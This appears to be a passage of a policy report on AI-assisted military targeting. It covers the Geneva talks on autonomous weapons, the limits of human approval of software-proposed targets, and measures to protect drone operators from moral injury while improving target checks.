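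The June order sides with the Pentagon on the principle, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. The case for this is that elected leaders and their officers should decide how to fight because, unlike a company, they answer to the public. The case for the safeguard is that "lawful" is a weak limit here, since American policy permits fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior review.

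A supplier's ban would keep a person in the decision, but it could not ensure that the person had anything useful to do. The military could comply by having an officer approve each target in a few seconds.

### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war worldwide, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target human beings, and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians. It also proposed requiring that people be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

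These proposals come closer than the American directive to giving supervisors what they need. A commander can understand the decision to use a weapon that attacks only tanks, for an hour, in an empty area. Setting such limits means that people make much of the judgment before the attack begins, when there is time to think. These limits would also have ruled out searching for propane tanks beside a busy gas station.

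According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, states have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. At the review conference in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the midpoint (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

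Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By the last night, supporters had dropped the word "protocol" and proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30 on Saturday morning, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

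Løvold favours a treaty and sees this decision as a defeat, but it allows the talks to continue. An expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A binding protocol is still possible, but any state that dislikes it can again refuse consent.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties have bound many countries, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to bind the armies that use them most.

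### The case against a treaty

Russia and the United States argue that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. India has called a binding treaty premature.

This argument has some force, because the law already obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, which directly requires them to seek information. But the word "feasible" weakens this duty. An officer with 20 seconds can do very little, and the law doesn't clearly require the commander to allow more time. New rules could address this without replacing the old ones.

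American diplomats have also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, they cited examples such as munitions that deactivate themselves and software that shows commanders where civilians are. The June order also presents AI as a way to minimise civilian harm. If this is true, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. That would be a reason to permit weapons that prove more accurate, but Airwars found no sign that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The Red Cross proposals would leave many of the American examples legal.

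Opponents also worry about rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports the view that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A treaty could ease that pressure if everyone kept it, but cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones would not show whether a software update had let them attack without an operator's approval.

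### An officer with a list

Suppose an officer at headquarters receives targets from software and has 20 seconds to approve or refuse each one. A human pilot then bombs the approved targets. This hypothetical case resembles some accounts of Lavender.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover the officer? | What it would give them |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Barely, since a person selects each target | No senior review of the software, and no minimum time |
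| House draft bill | Probably, through mission planning | Depends on the final wording |
| June 2026 order | Yes, as a user of military AI | Better testing and training, but no more time |
| Red Cross proposals on autonomous weapons | No | Nothing |
| Existing law of war | Yes | A duty to verify the target, as far as feasible |
| Miller's account of command responsibility | It covers the officer's commander | A superior who must keep the process under control |
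| Geneva instrument | Unknown | Unknown |

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to find targets, point them out and rank them, as long as an operator makes the final selection. An officer's click can therefore be enough to avoid the senior review. The Red Cross proposals are similarly limited to weapons that select targets themselves. So the rules are much looser when someone approves a target without being able to check it than when no one approves it at all.

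The reason for the difference is that an officer can refuse a strike, and requiring human approval is justified if it leads someone to refuse even one strike on a school. But the power to refuse is of little use without evidence about the target, and the experiments with random advice suggest that people often defer when they have no evidence.

The commander is usually in a better position to answer for the result than the officer who approves the target. Before the first target appears, a commander can order an audit of the software's errors, assign more reviewers or give them ten minutes per review. Miller's standard is the only one in the table that puts the duty on the commander. If the commander keeps the limit at 20 seconds after learning that reviewers miss half the errors, the officer's approval should not protect the commander from blame.

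## Measures to protect operators and oversight

A commander who gave that officer more than 20 seconds per target would still have to decide how the officer should use the time. A useful measure has to lower the risk of moral injury without making target checks worse, and some measures achieve one at the expense of the other. Military units have tried a few measures, researchers have tested others on civilians or in laboratories, and several are only proposals.

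### Redesigning the officer's task

The delivery-drone experiment suggests that a supervisor needs only two workable options to feel that the decision is theirs. A targeting screen could offer "approve", "refuse" and "keep watching", provided that choosing to wait doesn't count against the officer. The experiment used online volunteers and measured how responsible they felt, but not moral injury or how well they checked. An officer with real options might stop more bad strikes and feel worse about the ones they missed, though they should also feel less trapped.

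Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the software's. In the laboratory experiments with random advice, people answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first, so the step may still have helped somewhat. Its surest benefit is the record it leaves. If an officer's first answers are right 80 per cent of the time and their final answers 70 per cent, the commander can see that the software is making that officer less accurate. The record could also be painful for an officer who reads in their own log that they had thought a target was a school and changed their mind because of the software.

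A minimum review time would prevent operators from approving targets within a few seconds. A ten-minute minimum would limit an operator to 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. This proposal is inferred from the experiments. Extra time also helps only if operators have something to examine. More time with the outdated Minab file, for example, would probably not have helped. Commanders would need an exception for incoming missiles and troops under fire, and somebody would have to count how often they used it.

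The case for limiting strikes comes from experience. In *Avengers in Wrath*, Blair and House (2017), a drone pilot and a counsellor who worked with drone crews, report that some crews could not remember everyone they had killed. For years, except during leave and trips, crews were rarely more than 72 hours from possibly having to kill again. Blair and House think this pace eventually flattens a person's emotional response to killing, leaving little immediate distress but the greatest long-term harm. If they are right, limiting strikes per shift is not enough. They recommend at least two weeks away at a time, and periods when whole units stop combat flying.

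Limiting the number of strikes per officer may not prevent negative reactions, since the number of strikes did not predict them in interviews with 74 crew members. A limit would probably still improve checking, because rested people make fewer mistakes. But if the military wanted the same number of strikes, it would have to spread them over more officers, some of them less experienced.

### Planting known mistakes

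One proposal is for units to measure how well officers check the software's recommended targets by planting known mistakes among them. An instructor might take the file on a real school, label it "barracks" and add it to the queue. The system would have to block any attack on a planted target, so that an officer who missed the mistake would kill nobody. Airports already use a similar method, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

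An officer who rejects 40 of 50 planted mistakes has a catch rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. If the officer had rejected eight out of ten, the interval would be about 49 to 94 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. A unit would therefore have to plant mistakes for weeks before judging any one person.

The catch rate for planted mistakes can also be used to estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of planted mistakes, and investigators confirm that 60 of the real proposals they rejected were wrong. If the officers catch real mistakes at the same rate, there were about 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75, and about 15 got through. This estimate works only if planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. A crudely mislabelled school is easy to spot, and it is much harder to imitate an error like the one in Minab,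 which was in a file that everyone trusted.

Override rates, meaning how often officers reject or change the software's proposals, are fairly easy to track. A change in the rate can indicate a change in how carefully officers review proposals, though a single rate is weak evidence of review quality. An officer who rejects 10 per cent of proposals in the first hour and 1 per cent in the eighth, from the same mix of targets, has probably stopped checking them. Commanders would have to avoid setting a required rate, since officers could meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

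Planted mistakes should make officers more alert, because people defer more to software that is always right. The effect on moral injury is less clear. Campo found that crews could be shaken even by harm they had narrowly avoided, so officers could be hurt by learning that they had approved a school as a target, even if it was never in danger. If every officer misses the same planted mistake, the fault probably lies in the screen or the file, so the results could also protect individual officers from unfair blame.

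The effect of an audit depends largely on what commanders do with the results. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, a review of the field, that organisations which claim to have learned from an event but change nothing may do further harm, because staff see this as another betrayal. If commanders ignored an audit, officers would have written proof that their leaders had known about the errors.

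### Deciding beforehand who answers

Before a strike begins, a commander can also name the people responsible for each part of it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this through an "advance control directive", for times when people cannot usefully intervene. A weapon may act too fast, lose its radio link, or do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

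The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Together they would run the weapon through simulated missions, slowing the simulation for a fast weapon so they could examine each decision and speeding it up for one that mostly waits. The commander would then sign the directive. More senior commanders would have to understand its main points and accept ultimate responsibility for using the weapon.

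Devitt lists nine kinds of content. The table below applies them to an invented mission in which six drones without a radio link search an evacuated valley for rocket launchers.

| Content | Entry for the invented mission |
|---|---|
| Capability | Six drones with an hour of battery; the software sometimes mistakes farm machinery for launchers |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, no fog, and a valley that scouts found empty that morning |
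| Authorised mission | Attack rocket launchers only, inside a marked area, for 45 minutes |
| Law and policy | The rules of engagement and the lawyer's advice |
| Commander's goals and limits | Stop the rocket fire, but hold off if a civilian vehicle is within 200 metres |
| Responsibility | The colonel for authorising the mission, the maker for the test results, the launch team for confirming the conditions |
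| Safety | Break off and land if the camera fails |
| Damaged drones | Engineers disarm and recover them |
| Records | Video and the software's classification of every target, for later review |

Suppose a farmer comes back to the valley and a drone kills him after mistaking his combine harvester for a launcher. If the launch team skipped the morning check, it has to answer for that. If the maker hid how often the software confuses the two machines, it misled the colonel. If everyone followed the directive, the colonel accepted a known risk and cannot blame the software.

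The ban on flying in fog matters because a confidence score can mislead. Devitt points out that software may show 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when fog makes every vehicle look like one, or when the enemy has put out cardboard decoys.

A directive would improve checking before launch, when people have time to think, but there would be no checking once the drones had lost contact. Devitt cites extensive evidence from medicine that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, since patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. Devitt replies that designers can limit what a machine does and that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind. That answers only part of the problem, because the farmer may still do something the plan did not anticipate.

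Devitt expects advance control directives, which are still only a proposal, to help prevent moral injury by keeping a weapon's actions in line with the commander's values. But Devitt also thinks the potential for moral injury is great if the weapon causes unintended harm. People who give orders tend to feel highly responsible for the results, so signing a directive might concentrate guilt on one person, although that person would have had time and information. If commanders began signing directives without reading them, the directives would protect neither the commanders nor civilians.

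### Telling crews more about their targets

Blair and House noticed that crews found some strikes less traumatic the better they knew the target. They argue that the effect depends on the kind of enemy. Crews find it harder to kill a soldier who fights for understandable reasons as they get to know him, but the more they know about an Islamic State leader who has tortured hostages, the more necessary the strike seems. Blair and House think crews are worst off when they see clearly that the target is a human being but don't know why he has to die.

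A supervisor with sharp video and a label from the software is in almost exactly that position. Blair and House want crews to have as much information as possible, training in moral reasoning, and a squadron where people can safely argue about a target. Blair once got into a shouting match about a target in an operations centre.

More information could lower the risk of moral injury and improve checking, because a file detailed enough to show an officer why a strike is justified may also show when one is not. But Blair and House also value the "steely resolve" of a crew that agrees with the order, and such a crew may be slow to notice that it has the wrong man, so the file should include the evidence against the target. Blair and House's account comes from real crews but not from a trial, and the two interview studies that tested familiarity with the target found no overall effect.

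### Debriefing and counselling

Blair and House recommend a formal debriefing after every shot, time to talk with colleagues, and enough sleep. They describe a pilot, also a parent, who waited hours for a target to walk far enough away from his child. After the strike, the child returned and tried to put the father's body back together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over, a request a squadron can grant only if it has a crew to spare.

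Research on debriefing is less favourable. Williamson and colleagues cite a review that linked generic debriefing to negative outcomes among people whose jobs often expose them to trauma. They add that nobody knows whether any programme for these workers protects against moral injury. Discussing a particular strike with people who were there may have different effects from generic debriefing. The same review found that staff preferred group sessions led by someone credible who understood their work.

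A debriefing can also improve how operators check the system, if they admit what they missed. They are less likely to do so if what they say could affect their promotion, so a unit might keep debriefings separate from promotion decisions.

Blair and House recommend that counsellors have security clearances and watch missions from the operations centre, so that crews can't say the counsellor has no idea what the work is like. House worked inside the drone community. None of the evidence on embedded psychologists, leader support or socialising after missions comes from a controlled trial.

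Preparing operators before their first strike might also help. Williamson and colleagues recommend frankly discussing the moral dilemmas a job is likely to bring, and report that trials of virtual-reality training are still under way.

### Chaplains

Chaplains can offer confidential counselling, which may matter to a pilot who fears losing flight pay after a diagnosis. In September 2026, some chaplains in U.S. Army Europe and Africa attended a small training conference on AI. Campbell reports that it covered the dissociation that can come with flying attack drones by video feed, and the possibility that automated systems leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions. The conference did not test whether chaplains prevent moral injury.

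An article on a U.S. Army website proposes expanding the role of chaplains so that they also serve as AI ethicists and help assess and design military systems. Chaplains could then use what operators tell them to inform the design of the software. The role could also create a conflict of interest, since an operator might not confide in a chaplain who had approved the system that caused the harm.

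Sampson (2025) reports in *Hegseth orders overhaul of Chaplain Corps* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to restore the Chaplain Corps' focus on religious ministry. Military religious leaders have since objected to a new Pentagon office for religion, according to Campbell (2026) in *Hegseth Built a New Pentagon Office for Religion*. One Army chaplain asked what to tell a soldier who believes that an action is immoral but also that God commanded it. A chaplain who assured an operator that God approved of a strike might relieve the operator's guilt but also suppress a doubt that should have stopped the next strike.

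Researchers have tested chaplain-led treatments on veterans, with mixed results. In a trial that Williamson and colleagues summarise, 71 veterans attended eight group sessions led by a chaplain. Their PTSD symptoms improved, but so did those of veterans in ordinary group therapy. The chaplain's group did better only on distress about their relationship with a higher power.

### Treatments for moral injury

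The two best-known treatments, adaptive disclosure and Impact of Killing, both treat some guilt as justified. In adaptive disclosure, patients imagine a person who is compassionate but has high moral standards, such as a grandparent. They tell this person what happened and then voice the person's reply. A newer version adds letter-writing, meditation and a plan for repairing relationships. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) tested this version, and *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* (Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues, 2021) tested the older one.

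*Treatment for Moral Injury* (Burkman, Gloria and colleagues, 2022) describes Impact of Killing in detail, which now takes ten sessions. Patients first complete a questionnaire with statements such as "I deserve to suffer for killing". They then learn about common reactions to killing, and the therapist helps them question beliefs that seem mistaken. From the fifth session they turn to the guilt that remains. They write letters asking for forgiveness, usually first to the person they killed or failed to save, and finish with a plan for making amends.

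| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive disclosure, 2012 | 44 serving marines and sailors | None | PTSD (d = 0.79) and depression (d = 0.71) improved |
| Adaptive disclosure, 2021 | Serving marines and sailors, 62 of whom received it | Cognitive processing therapy, a standard PTSD treatment | No less effective |
| Enhanced adaptive disclosure, 2024 | 174 veterans | Present-centred therapy, which deals with current problems | Better functioning (d = 0.15) and PTSD (d = 0.39) after treatment, but no lasting advantage |
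| Impact of Killing, pilot | 33 veterans | Waiting list | Greater improvement in PTSD and general psychiatric symptoms |
| Impact of Killing, 2018 to 2023 | Veterans at several sites | Present-centred therapy | Better reported outcomes |

d is the size of an effect in standard deviations. Values near 0.2 count as small and those near 0.8 as large. The largest values in the table come from the trial with no comparison group, so some of the improvement in that trial might have happened without treatment.

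In the 2024 trial, 57 per cent of the patients assessed after enhanced adaptive disclosure had probably recovered their ability to function, against 36 per cent after present-centred therapy. But only 84 of the 174 veterans completed the six-month assessment, so the long-term results are uncertain. The main outcomes were functioning, PTSD, anger, aggression and drinking, and the researchers left shame for later papers. Improvement on these outcomes does not show that the treatment reduces moral injury, which it was partly designed to treat. The Military Health System's *Adaptive Disclosure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) concludes that the evidence is too immature to recommend for or against adaptive disclosure as a front-line treatment for PTSD.

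*Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial of Impact of Killing. UC San Francisco, where Maguen is a professor, announced the favourable result in August. Veeva's registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, *A novel posttraumatic stress disorder treatment for veterans with moral injury*, lists 100 participants. They included medics who felt responsible for someone they could not save, so the treatment might also suit a supervisor who never fired a weapon. Adaptive disclosure may better suit a supervisor who mainly feels betrayed, because it also covers wrongs that other people committed.

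Apparent progress in treating moral injury can fade. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment*, a review of 35 studies, describes 33 veterans who took part in group therapy based on accepting painful feelings. Their average score for moral transgressions fell from 17.2 to 14.9, then rose again.

Trials have tested these treatments on military patients, but not specifically on drone crews. Only 17 of the 174 veterans in the 2024 trial had served in the Air Force, so few could have come from its drone crews. The trials also did not test whether patients became better at checking targets. For a supervisor still on duty, making amends could include reporting the fault that led to a death, which might help the supervisor and prevent another death.

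### Hiding the footage

Software could blur or cut off the picture after impact, which would spare operators the sight of the results but also hide their mistakes from them. Blair and House oppose making the picture less detailed. They think crews would see less of what they need to see, and that it is a dishonest way to deal with killing.

As a compromise, a separate team could review the footage and tell the officer what went wrong without showing the bodies. The officer might learn that the "barracks" was a school and that a new wall was visible on recent images. That is enough to correct the next decision, though it could still cause guilt. The exposure would also shift to the review team, whose members could suffer as Jane did. Blurring the picture before impact would be much harder to defend, because it might hide a child while there was still time to stop the strike.

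### Splitting the decision

During the Covid pandemic, some experts advised hospitals to make difficult decisions in well-documented team meetings, partly to protect less experienced staff from moral injury. Williamson and colleagues report this as a recommendation, not a tested treatment. When a team reviews a strike, the benefit depends on the rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose two reviewers independently assess 1,000 proposed strikes, 100 of them wrong, and each rejects half of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the good ones.

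| Rule | Wrong targets approved | Good targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 90 |
| Two reviewers, and either can refuse | 25 | 171 |
| Two reviewers, and both must refuse | 75 | 9 |

A second reviewer therefore helps if either person can stop a strike, but lets more wrong targets through if both have to refuse.

Sharing the decision could also make each reviewer less careful. If either can refuse, the pair would do worse than one person alone only if each reviewer's catch rate fell from 50 to below about 29 per cent, because 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. The pair could therefore still do better despite considerable diffusion of responsibility, but only if the reviewers make different mistakes. That is more likely if each records a decision before hearing the other's, and if they work from different evidence.

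It is doubtful that sharing responsibility protects the reviewers themselves, since the 2019 Air Force survey linked it to PTSD symptoms. A unit could make one reviewer solely responsible for judging whether the building is military and the other for judging who is inside. Each would then have less reason to assume that somebody else had checked.
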